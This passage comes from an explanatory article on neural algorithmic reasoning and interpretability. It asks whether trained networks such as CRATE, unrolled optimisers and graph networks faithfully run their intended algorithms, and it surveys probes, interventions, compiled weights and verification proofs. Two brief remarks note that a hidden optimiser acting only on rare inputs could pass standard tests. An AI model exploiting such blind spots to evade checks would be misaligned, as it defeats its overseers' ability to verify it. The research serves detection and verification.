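| Softmax added | 0.50 |
| Shrinking left out | 0.75 |

With one token, the softmax weight is always 1, so attention returns the token's own component. Without the shrinking to offset this, the component grows and its contribution to Rᶜ doubles.

Hu and colleagues then trained four versions of the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes:

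| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step as derived, with Uₖ on the left | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Same, with the sign reversed so that the step lowers Rᶜ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE as released, with learned W | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign improves accuracy considerably. But the two most accurate versions both depart from the derivation, and nothing in the objective justifies transposing the output matrix. A designer who wanted the most accurate classifier would therefore depart from the algorithm that makes the network interpretable.

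Hu and colleagues also tracked the whole objective with its sign reversed, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, so that lower is better. In untrained networks, this measure fell through roughly the first nine of twelve layers and then rose. Since attention alone raises Rᶜ, they suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step does some of the compressing. Training raised the measure at almost every layer. They suggest that too much compression discards information the classifier needs, and that training counteracts this.

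The attention-only result contradicts CRATE's derivation but not Yu and colleagues' measurements, which cover the combined effect of both steps in complete networks. The findings about training are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues found that training helps the layers reduce Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries, while Hu and colleagues found that it makes the whole objective worse. Both can be true because only the whole objective includes R, which falls if training leaves the tokens less spread out. The objective can then get worse even while the other two terms improve. The groups also used different datasets, and Hu and colleagues' formula uses the number of nonzero entries instead of their share. Plotting all three terms separately for the same trained network would show which explanation is right. For now, the evidence supports saying that trained CRATE networks make tokens more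 compact and sparser with depth, but not that they optimise the sparse rate reduction.

The objective seems somewhat related to performance. Among CRATE variants of one width, Hu and colleagues found that networks with a better average value of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. But adding the objective to the training loss raised the released version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 0.1 points.

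### Requiring every layer to make progress

Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, observe that trained unrolled transformers often fail to improve steadily from layer to layer. One reason is that nothing makes the learned weights satisfy the conditions under which a layer would lower its objective. Their solution is to make progress a condition of training:

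average loss after layer l ≤ (1 − α) × average loss after layer l − 1

The loss here measures only the error on the task and does not include the sparse rate reduction. In a classifier, a shared output layer turns the tokens at every depth into a prediction, which gives each layer its own loss. If α is 0.1, the loss must fall by at least 10% per layer, which leaves at most 8% of the starting loss after 24 layers.

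Each layer's condition has a penalty weight, and training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the network to reduce the final loss plus the weighted violations. The second raises the weight of every violated condition and lowers the others, though never below zero. The researchers prove that each condition holds approximately with high probability, under assumptions that include enough data and a sufficiently flexible network.

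The researchers also applied the method to ordinary pre-trained transformers. When they trained RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, normally to classify film reviews, its loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. With the constraints, its loss fell smoothly from layer to layer, and its accuracy held up better when the researchers added more noise to the word vectors than in training. The constraints made little difference to an unrolled transformer on the same task. In nine tests on removing noise from video, the constraints improved results under heavier noise in five, made little difference in three and made results slightly worse in one.

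Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Another AI model, acting as judge, chose the constrained version's answers 50% of the time with clean inputs and 70% with heavy noise. The method needs one extra number per layer and some tuning, and the researchers describe the added computation as negligible. When they tested different values of α on film reviews, accuracy at familiar noise levels fell by less than 0.3%.

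The constraints would rule out failures like the thermometer network's jump to 77 degrees, which increases the error. But they specify how much progress each layer must make, on average over many inputs, and not how it must do so. Training could make the loss fall more steadily from layer to layer even in RoBERTa and Llama, which were not derived from any optimisation algorithm. Steady progress is therefore weak evidence that a layer performs a particular step.

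### What "white box" covers

The longer CRATE paper calls a network white-box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They derive a causal CRATE for text, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and argue that standard networks, including transformers, can also be interpreted as unrolled algorithms for compressing data. That broader claim is hard to test with CRATE's own measure, the sparse rate reduction, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, it isn't properly defined for a transformer that uses one set of matrices to compare tokens and another to pass information.

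Every part of CRATE has a role that a reader can name. The attention step mixes tokens according to their similarity within certain subspaces, and the next step represents them using a dictionary. This description fits every CRATE network, whatever its weights. The attention experiment also shows that a part's effect can differ from its named role.

The description also leaves out what the subspaces and dictionaries represent. The networks in the CIFAR experiments had 12 layers, each with 6 subspaces and a dictionary of 384 columns. To explain one of these networks, a reader would have to interpret 72 subspaces and 4,608 dictionary columns, for example by finding whether a subspace groups image patches by texture or by object. CRATE's subspaces and dictionaries come entirely from training, so a reader has nothing like LISTA's measurement matrix to check them against.

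Some of what CRATE learns seems to match recognisable objects. Yang and colleagues used a standard method to extract object outlines from networks trained only to classify. CRATE-α scored 1.1 out of 100 for outline accuracy, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary vision transformer of the same nominal size. This is a clear improvement, but the score is still far too low to establish what most of the subspaces represent.

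## Whether the trained network still runs the intended algorithm

A network's layout, answers and internal steps each need separate evidence. The thermometer network that passed through 77 degrees had the intended layout and gave correct answers, but it didn't follow the algorithm's steps. A network that copied every message of belief propagation at the round table would follow the algorithm exactly and still overstate Ann's chance of a cold.

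In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues call an interpretation generic if it fits every network of a given design, as CRATE's does. A specific interpretation depends on the weights and identifies the algorithm that a particular trained network carries out. For example, a network unrolled from a sparse-recovery method may still count as doing sparse recovery after training, but we can't tell from this what its learned dictionary contains. The algorithmic alignment gap appears when training preserves the generic interpretation but not the specific one. The relation between the matrices of a trained LISTA network is evidence for a specific interpretation, since most other weights would not satisfy it.

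### Insertion sort: correct answers by another route

Sorting is a good test of faithfulness because all correct sorting methods return the same list. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort and recorded the two parts of its loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final answer fell quickly, while the loss on the hints hardly moved. A representative hint was rarely right at any of the 15 transitions in a run on 16 items.

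Mylonas and Spyropoulos then used the network's own output decoder as a probe, a small model that reads some quantity from a network's internal vectors. The decoder normally runs once, at the end, but they ran it after every step on 64 lists of 16 items. It returned 5 fully sorted lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

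Luck can't explain this, because 16 items have about 21 trillion possible orders. The rising count suggests that the processor did much of the sorting. The decoder could have done it instead, since the vectors still carry the unsorted values, but then it should have done about as well at step 2 as at step 10.

The network could sort faster than insertion sort because every item is connected to every other. In a single round, it could count how many items are smaller than each one, which gives each item's final position. Nobody has shown that it does this. The probe is good evidence against insertion sort, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that early decoding cannot reveal which method the network follows, partly because they used the decoder at steps where it does not normally run. Their loss curves also stop after 1,000 training steps, and a longer run might have fitted the hints better.

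To get a network that does follow insertion sort, they restricted what it can carry from one step to the next. The list becomes a chain, and each position holds a value and one of six labels. Take the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, whose first three items are already sorted. One label marks the 3 as the item to insert, and another marks the 6 as the item to compare it with. Since 6 is larger, the two values swap and the labels move one place left. The same happens with the 4. The 2 is smaller than the 3, so the insertion is complete and the labels jump ahead to the 7.

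The network learns when to swap and how the labels move. It doesn't learn to compare numbers, because each link carries a bit that marks which of its two values is larger. After every step, four linear layers turn each position's vector into a four-bit code for its label. Only the codes and the values pass to the next step, so the network can't carry a partly worked-out answer from one step to the next.

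After training on lists of 16 items, this network got every label, every value and every final order right on lists of 64 and 128. This is a demanding test because sorting 128 random items by neighbouring swaps takes about 4,000 swaps, compared with about 60 for 16 items. The network makes at most one swap per step, so even a small error rate would have caused mistakes in most of the lists.

The network learned to sort only when training included a separate target for whether the current insertion had finished. The 7's neighbours don't show whether the 3 has reached its place further down the chain, so the design includes a "virtual node" that reads all the links and sends a summary to every position. This made the necessary information available, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos initially expected training on labels and values to be enough. But the network sorted every list only with the extra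 target, and sorted none without it, even at length 16.

This is much better evidence of faithfulness than correct sorting alone, because every label matched the reference run and nothing else passed between steps. But the designers supplied the chain, the comparisons, the labels and the signal that ends each insertion, which together make up most of insertion sort. The result may also not hold for much longer lists, because the virtual node divides its attention among all the links, and the link that matters could get too little. Counting each direction separately, a list of 16 has 30 links and a list of 128 has 254.

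### Breadth-first search: every hint correct, and still the wrong algorithm

The sorting network barely learned its hints, but *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* describes networks that matched every hint and still learned something other than the algorithm. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied breadth-first search, in which the set of reached nodes expands by one link per step. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far.

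Twenty-three copies of a network were trained on 6,000 graphs of up to 16 nodes, with only the random starting weights and the order of the data varying between copies. At each step, the network receives its own previous prediction of which nodes the search has reached, a hidden vector for each node, and each node's number of neighbours divided by 8.

The hardest test graphs were deep and dense. Each was a chain of 64 clusters of 16 fully interconnected nodes, and the farthest node was 77 links away on average. Seventeen of the 23 networks handled these graphs perfectly. The other six were correct for a while, then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One was exact until step 16 but had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached by step 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

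All six flooding networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. The hints could not expose the fault because 99% of those graphs were at most five links deep. After step five, only 156 of 61,200 nodes had not yet been reached, so a network that eventually labels every node as reached is almost always right.

To locate the fault, the researchers altered the trained networks while they ran, without changing the weights. Breadth-first search needs only the graph and the set of nodes reached so far, so resetting the hidden vectors to zero should not harm a network that runs it. Resetting them every four steps, while keeping the set of reached nodes, made five of the six flooding networks perfect and none of the networks worse. In those five, the flood must therefore build up in the hidden vectors. The sixth floods within five steps and did not recover.

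The next intervention identified the trigger. In training, 99% of nodes had 11 neighbours or fewer, while every node in the clusters has at least 15. When the researchers set the neighbour input to 1.0 everywhere, as if every node had eight neighbours, all the networks became exact on all 21 sets of test graphs. Higher settings brought the flood forward, as in this network:

| Input at every node | Neighbours it stands for | Steps before the flood |
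|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | about 13 | 48 |
| 1.9 | about 15 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 24 | 2 |

Tests on mazes helped separate the effect of the input from that of the graph's shape. Maze nodes have about two neighbours each, and none of the 23 networks flooded on them, even when the farthest node was 403 links away. When the input was falsely set to 1.9, all six faulty networks flooded on the mazes, so a high input is enough to make them flood even on a sparse graph.

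The hidden vector might still be counting steps and marking everything as reached after a certain number. To test this, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi gave the networks a typical input for the first k steps and the true one afterwards. If the vector counts steps regardless of the input, the typical steps should also bring the flood closer. If only a high input moves the vector, the flood should come k steps late. The network in the table normally floods at step 16. After 32 typical steps, it flooded at step 40, between the predictions of step 33 for pure counting and step 48 for pure drift under high input. By criteria set in advance, none of the six networks counts, three drift, and three fall in between. The interventions establish where the fault is and what triggers it, but not what the moving part of the vector represents.

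Three repairs removed every failure of this network: fixing the neighbour input at a typical value, training without that input, and adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. A fourth change was less reliable. Training usually adjusts the weights by tracing errors back through all the earlier steps, and this change blocked that at each step. None of the 23 networks then flooded, compared with six before, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). The researchers probed three of the changed networks, and all three still flooded when the input was high enough. In a variant that sums over neighbours instead of averaging, 10 of 23 networks failed even with the change.

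Some of SALSA-CLRS's own baseline networks also flood. They receive no neighbour count, so the cause must be different, but nobody has identified it. Of 25 that fitted small graphs well, four flooded on the chains of clusters, and each also flooded on the mazes from nearly the same step. The earliest of these floods began at step 18. The search ends sooner than that on most of the benchmark's test graphs, so the benchmark's scores mostly don't reflect the fault.

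A premature flood is not goal-like, but a hidden optimiser that acted only on rare inputs, after many normal steps, would also pass the tests that these six networks passed.

### Comparing learned networks with a compiled one

Another approach is to write the correct weights by hand and compare them with the weights that training finds. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) does this for graph attention networks, which combine messages from neighbouring nodes using softmax weights. It uses neural compilation, which translates an algorithm directly into weights without training.

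The compiled Bellman–Ford network gives each node four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. The four towns S, A, B and C have the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After round 2, town B should hold (5, 1, 0.25, 0.5), because the best route found so far is 5 km long and comes through A. The network uses attention instead of taking the minimum of the two route lengths to B, 6 km through S and 5 km through A. If it multiplies these lengths by −10 before the softmax, A receives over 99.99% of the weight.

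A compiled network needs only about 500 parameters to run Bellman–Ford, and a similar network runs breadth-first search. A compiled network proves that its layout can run the algorithm, so if training fails on the same layout, a lack of capacity isn't the reason. The researchers made two changes to the standard design, though they say neither is strictly necessary. In the standard design, road lengths affect how much attention a neighbour gets but not the content of its message, which makes it awkward to keep a running total. The compiled Bellman–Ford network therefore also feeds road lengths into each node's vector. Both compiled networks also add a bias to the attention step, which makes a node keep its current state by default but ties the network to one size of graph.

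They also trained at least 128 ordinary networks per algorithm and tested them on inputs larger than those in training:

| Algorithm | Average accuracy with hints | Average accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

All three algorithms scored around 99% on inputs of the training sizes. Hints clearly did not help here, but the gap between the columns may not mean much, because the runs with hints used slightly more varied settings, which lowered some of the averages.

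Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by how well a network predicts the hints and how closely its attention matches the compiled network's. For both breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, the learned attention somewhat resembled the compiled pattern in the first steps and then diverged. The predicted hints were also accurate only early on. They found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and its faithfulness. The networks trained on breadth-first search were the most accurate, but they conclude that even these did not learn the algorithm faithfully.

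That conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because a compiled network is one of many ways to run an algorithm. A network that stored distances in different units, or spread each distance over several numbers, would have quite different weights and still run Bellman–Ford. Comparing attention is fairer because the best neighbour is the same in any units. But in breadth-first search a node's predecessor is final once the search reaches it, so later differences in attention could be harmless. Saldyt and Kambhampati themselves suggest that hint predictions may be poor because the decoder fails to read the right information from the vectors.

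They hypothesise that networks fail on depth-first search because training favours shallow parallel algorithms, specifically those in the class NC. Many processors working together can finish an NC algorithm in a number of steps that grows very slowly with the size of the input. Breadth-first search is in this class because it can expand all the frontier nodes at once. Computer scientists conjecture that depth-first search is not, because each move depends on the one before.

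The two algorithms also differ in ways unrelated to parallelism, and the researchers controlled for two of these. Depth-first search has longer runs, so they rewrote the breadth-first hints to expand one neighbour at a time, and breadth-first accuracy stayed at 92.9%. Depth-first search also has more complicated hints. Accuracy on it stayed at 11.7% when they cut its hints down to the kinds that breadth-first search uses.

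These controls make the hypothesis more plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from three algorithms. Depth-first search also has to remember the whole path it may need to backtrack along, which could be the real difficulty. The discrete sorting network shows that training can produce a strictly sequential procedure, at least with detailed supervision. If the hypothesis is right, it is encouraging for methods like belief propagation, which updates all its messages at once, provided the messages settle in a few rounds.

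Starting training from compiled weights that correctly implement the algorithm does not ensure that the network will still run it after training. When Saldyt and Kambhampati tried this, average accuracy fell from 100% to just over 80%. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data, and the best runs stayed perfect or nearly so.

### Limiting how far training moves the weights

Zhang and colleagues propose starting at weights that implement an algorithm exactly, then training with a penalty on distance from those weights. The starting algorithm doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the weights that implement it are close to weights that are.

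Their example is recognising textures with the scattering transform, an algorithm that slides wavelets, which are small striped patterns, across an image and records how strongly each one matches at every position. It does the same to the resulting maps, then averages each map over a wide area. These averages measure features such as how much fine horizontal striping an image contains and how unevenly the striping is spread. Because a texture repeats itself, the averages from one large image are close to those for that kind of texture in general.

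The researchers built a network whose initial filters compute this transform exactly, with a linear classifier on top. They trained the classifier alone and then the whole network, adding a penalty that grows with the filters' distance from their starting values. With all the training data, test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Filters fixed | Strong penalty | No penalty | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
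| DTD (47 kinds of texture) | 35.4% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 34.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 40.6% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| SuroTex (textures) | 94.6% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |

The strong penalty lowers accuracy by 1 to 7 points compared with no penalty, with the largest drop on MINC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures. On that dataset, another network that keeps its wavelets fixed but adds large learned layers reached 69.6%.

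Starting at the algorithm helps a great deal when there are few examples. With one training image per class on SuroTex, the network scored 60.1% without a penalty and 58.9% with a strong one, compared with 49.0% from a random start and 34.7% with fixed filters. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the distance the network moves, divided by the square root of the number of examples, so a network that moves half as far needs about a quarter of the data for the same guarantee. The theorem covers accuracy on new images and does not guarantee that the network remains interpretable.

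For that, the researchers examined the trained filters in three ways:

- A wavelet's weights must sum to zero. The typical filter stayed close to this, and closer with a stronger penalty, while filters from a random start did not. The worst filters drifted further as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the drift. This test can only rule a filter out, since many filters that are not wavelets also sum to zero.
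- They fitted the nearest wavelet of the original family to each filter. Filters that had moved less fitted better. Among filters that had moved equally far, those that started as wavelets fitted much better than those that started at random.
- They compared the direction, frequency and width of each fitted wavelet with the original. With the strong penalty these hardly changed. Without it they shifted substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT.

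A reader can therefore still describe most filters in the strongly penalised network as detectors for stripes of a known width and direction. This interpretation is specific, because it depends on the trained weights, but it is approximate. It also describes the filters better than it describes the computation as a whole. For example, training can mix maps that the scattering transform keeps separate, although the penalty discourages this too.

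A small change in the weights can also have a large effect when an algorithm repeats. In the thermometer example, an exact gradient step with μ = 0.25 halves the old estimate and adds 0.25 times the sum of the readings. If training changes only the multiplier on the sum, from 0.25 to 0.26, the estimates settle at about 40 degrees instead of 38.5, and the layer no longer takes a gradient step for any value of μ. This change would barely increase a distance penalty. For the texture network, comparing its intermediate maps with those of the scattering transform on the same images would be a more direct check.

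### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A wrong answer shows that the network departs from a correct algorithm | Which of several correct methods the network uses |
| Hints | The named intermediate states match on the inputs tested | What else the vectors carry, and what happens on other inputs |
| Probes | Some information is present at a given step | Whether the network uses it |
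| Interventions | Changing a part or an input changes the behaviour | What the part represents, and whether other parts matter elsewhere |
| Weight comparison | How far the weights are from a known implementation, independently of any test input | Whether different weights run the same algorithm |

CRATE's layer measurements are similar to probes, since they show that a quantity falls with depth but not which step lowers it.

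Interventions give stronger evidence when the examiner can use the algorithm to predict the result. In the road example, B's distance after round 2 is 5 km, so C, 1 km further on, should get 6 km in the next round. An examiner who thinks they have found where the network stores B's distance can replace that value with the one from another map, where B is 3 km away. If the network runs Bellman–Ford and the examiner has the right place, C's distance should become 4 km. A probe alone could show that the network stores B's distance, but not that the network uses it to compute C's.

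Interpretability researchers call this approach causal abstraction. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) apply it to transformers in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, because an architecture that can express an algorithm may not learn it in training. For graph networks, *MINAR* adapts methods for finding the components responsible for a task and tests them on two trained networks. Sun and Toneva ask in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* whether one can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without fully interpreting either. A reliable test of this kind would be well suited to comparisons with a compiled network, because the examiner already knows what that network computes.

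All of these methods except weight comparison depend on the inputs that the examiner chooses. An examiner who compared the six flooding networks' hints with the algorithm's only on the training graphs would have found no errors. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi exposed the fault by asking which conditions the training set left out and testing the networks on deep, dense graphs. The choice of inputs matters less for the discrete sorting network, because its few labels and comparison bits allow only a limited number of local situations, and an examiner could check all of them.

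## Architectures and training rules under which the algorithm can be checked

An examiner could check every local situation that can arise in the discrete sorting network, but most networks are far too complicated to check this way. Some architectures and training rules still provide guarantees that go beyond tests on chosen inputs. The strongest guarantees cover every step on inputs of any size, while the weakest cover only a layer's average behavior.

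### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

Verifying a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given range. Suppose the network uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each unit may or may not output zero, so 30 units can produce over a billion combinations, and 300 units about 10⁹⁰.

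No fast method is likely to verify every network, because a small network can encode a hard logic problem. Let each variable be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One ReLU unit can compute min(1, a + b + (1 − c)), which equals 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is true. Two more units per variable can compute |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. If the network adds up these values for m clauses and n variables, its output can reach m + n/2 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a method that quickly verified every network would prove that P equals NP.

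Verification tools avoid some of this difficulty by checking narrower properties, such as whether a classifier keeps its answer when the pixels of one picture change slightly. Over such a small range of inputs, most units stay either on or off, and the tool only has to split the rest into cases. The size of network it can handle depends largely on how many units it has to split, and checking a property over all possible inputs can mean splitting nearly all of them. Graph algorithms add another difficulty because they accept inputs of any size, and a proof for graphs with 16 nodes does not cover graphs with 17.

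### Finite states and hard attention

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, avoid both problems by restricting what a graph network can store and pass on. Their design has three restrictions:

- **Finite states.** After every step, each node and each edge must be in one of a few fixed states.
- **Hard attention.** Each node takes a message from only one node, the one with the highest attention score. Ordinary attention blends all the messages, and the blend changes as the number of neighbours grows.
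- **A separate channel for numbers.** Quantities such as road lengths never enter the nodes' vectors. They affect attention only through a bit that marks the edge with the best (lowest or highest) number. If the algorithm has to add two numbers, the network selects that operation and an external module carries it out.

During training, the choices of state and neighbour start out soft and gradually harden. Once training ends, the network always takes the top-scoring option.

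Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, a shorter account of the work, uses breadth-first search as its example. A node is either discovered or not, and an edge either is or isn't a pointer to a node's parent in the search. If a message carries its sender's state, a node's next state depends on its own state and the sender's, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 cases:

| Node's state | Sender's state | Correct next state |
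|---|---|---|
| Not discovered | Not discovered | Not discovered |
| Not discovered | Discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Not discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered |

An edge's next state depends on its current state and on what passed along it in each direction. The edge has two possible states, and each direction can carry no message, a message from a discovered node or a message from an undiscovered one, so there are at most 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. An examiner can run all of them through the trained network and compare the results with the algorithm's.

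The examiner must also check that each node selects the correct neighbour. In breadth-first search, an undiscovered node must give a discovered neighbour a higher score than an undiscovered one. The bit that marks the best number must also raise the score for every pair of states, so that it breaks ties correctly. Because there are so few states, this again takes only a short list of comparisons.

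These checks are enough for a proof about any graph. If the network's states match the algorithm's before a step, every node takes its input from the right neighbour and makes the right transition, so the states also match after the step. They match at the start, and therefore at every later step. A larger graph has more nodes but no new kinds of local situation. Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, cautions that exhaustive verification is exact only for the instance it enumerates, but here the enumeration covers the local transitions that make up every run.

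An ordinary processor with a hidden vector of 128 numbers has too many possible states to check this way. Even if we rounded each number to one of two values, a single node could be in 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova went through the transitions and attention scores of their trained networks by hand and confirmed that they were correct. The test results agree. On SALSA-CLRS, their networks scored 100% on all six tasks at every size up to 1,600 nodes. At 800 nodes, the two baselines in their comparison got the following shares of whole graphs right:

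| Task | Standard message-passing network | Pointer graph network | Discrete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 0.9% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanning trees | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent sets | 0% | 18.0% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | 17.1% | 100% | 100% |

The pointer graph network still got 98.7% of individual nodes right on breadth-first search. Without the finite states, the new design did no better than the baselines, so the restriction that makes the network checkable also accounts for much of its accuracy. Training took little extra time. Training on one algorithm took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and training a processor network shared by all six took five to six hours.

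### What the enumeration proof assumes

The proof covers individual steps, but not how many to run. Mohsenvand points out that the discrete network runs for the true number of steps, which is supplied from outside the network. In breadth-first search, extra steps change nothing, but stopping too soon leaves distant nodes undiscovered. The external number module also has to be correct, which is a smaller assumption because the module consists of ordinary operations such as addition.

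A proof applies only to the weights the examiner checked. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova don't guarantee that training will produce a correct network, though they found training fairly reliable in practice. If a network failed the check, the developers could train again.

The design's biggest limitation is its reliance on hints, which require someone to already have the algorithm and be able to express it in a few states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried training networks on breadth-first search without hints, but none got a perfect score on the validation graphs. The best networks tended to use their k states to number nodes by distance from the starting point, which works only up to distance k. Having finitely many states made this fault easy to diagnose.

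Mohsenvand has since shown that finite checks can also work for networks trained on answers alone. Like his CLRS-30 networks, his strictest design, cold attention, works on pairs of items, but from one round to the next it carries only the results of comparing counts. He put a cold attention layer beside a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters and trained the layer to chain statements like "Maria is the mother of Tom" to determine whether one person is another's ancestor. The training questions had at most 16 statements each. With 1,000 statements, the combined system still answered every question correctly, while the language model alone fell to 44%.

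Twenty-three layers learned the task, and two finite checks on their trained weights proved them all correct for any number of statements, as long as nobody in the family was their own ancestor. The proof assistant Lean also checked the proof for nine of them. This is stronger than testing, and nobody had to supply the intermediate states. But the proof doesn't cover how the language model interprets each sentence. If the model interprets "mother" as "daughter", the verified layer will make valid inferences from a false statement.

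The layer also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 people, it stores a million pair states and processes about a billion combinations of three people in every round.

### When low training loss guarantees Bellman–Ford

Enumeration doesn't work for a network that handles distances as real numbers. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough training loss can guarantee that such a network approximates Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size.

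Their simplest network has five learned numbers. Leaving out its ReLUs, it updates each town's distance by

new x = w × min( p × neighbour's distance + q × road length + b ) + c

where the minimum runs over the town's neighbours and the town itself, with a road of length zero. This is a Bellman–Ford step whenever wp = wq = 1 and wb + c = 0. The weights don't have to take one particular set of values. For example, p = q = 2 and w = ½ would make the network calculate in units of half a kilometre, which makes no difference to the answer. This avoids the main problem with Saldyt and Kambhampati's comparison between learned and compiled weights.

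The training set has eight graphs, each with one or two roads. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the network's answer for a true distance x on any graph is off by at most ε(x + 1). With errors below 0.0005, the answer for a distance of 100 km would be off by at most 1.01 km. The proof works because the network's two ReLUs allow only four linear formulas, and the eight graphs are enough to rule out the wrong ones.

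Larger networks have room for other computations, so the main theorem adds a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters:

loss = average error + η × (number of nonzero parameters)

Nerem and colleagues show that a network with L message-passing layers, whose internal sub-networks each have m layers, can run K steps of Bellman–Ford with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters, or 10 when K, L and m are all 2. They then choose training graphs that no network can fit accurately with fewer. A network close to the minimum loss therefore has no spare parameters for computing anything else, which is close to what someone checking for a hidden optimiser would want to establish.

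If the loss is within ε of its minimum, every computed distance is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct one, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem requires ε < η < 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)). Since the minimum is η(mL + mK + K), an examiner can calculate how far the trained network's loss is above it. This check requires only the weights and a few small graphs, and the guarantee covers every graph whose road lengths are non-negative and add up to less than a preset limit.

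Gradient descent can't minimise a count of nonzero parameters, because the count changes in jumps. Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead, as LASSO does. They trained a network on two steps of Bellman–Ford, reported that its loss met the theorem's conditions, and tested it on graphs with 1,000 nodes. Its average relative error was about 0.35%, compared with 1.8% for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran each network three times in a row to get six steps, the error was 0.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it.

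Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the theorem with a version that needs only K + 1 training graphs and uses a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly. But the penalty's strength and the road lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with K. Their experiments covered two and three steps, and the error did not grow between 64 and 1,024 nodes. They also proved that suitable training sets exist for a broader class of algorithms, including some forms of dynamic programming, though in general the proof doesn't give a practical way to build them.

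Neither group proves that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a result about training, but for infinitely wide networks that learn an algorithm's local rules from binary instructions. For a real network, the examiner has to calculate the loss after training and check whether it is low enough for the theorem to apply.

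### Falling back to a classical step

Safeguarding checks each learned step while the network runs, testing whether the new estimate meets a condition such as lowering the objective. If it doesn't, the system discards the estimate and takes a step of the classical algorithm instead. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2023) describes this as one of the established ways of making unrolled networks converge.

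The thermometer network that passed through 77 degrees illustrates the effect. Its objective is 2.5 at the starting estimate of 37 and 1,482.5 at 77, so a safeguard would reject the first learned step. A gradient step with μ = 0.25 would replace it and give 37.75. The second learned layer would then subtract 38.5 and output −0.75, which the safeguard would also reject. A second gradient step would bring the final estimate to 38.125. Each step is now legitimate, but the answer is worse than the network's answer without the safeguard, which would have been exactly 38.5.

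Like BPNN-D's fixed-point guarantee, a safeguard works for any weights and doesn't require the input to resemble the training data. It does require an extra check for every layer, plus a classical step whenever the check fails. The check establishes only that an accepted step made progress. Many different steps can lower an objective, and the check doesn't explain why the network produced a particular one. As with Hybrid ISTA, the step it produces can affect the answer if the system stops early.

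### Constraints that hold on average

Designers can also require each layer to make progress during training, as Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues did for transformers. The 2023 work by Hadou and colleagues applied the idea to unrolled optimisers. Their main constraint concerns the slope of the objective, which is zero at a minimum:

average slope after layer l ≤ (1 − ε) × average slope after layer l − 1

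An alternative version uses the distance to the correct answer.

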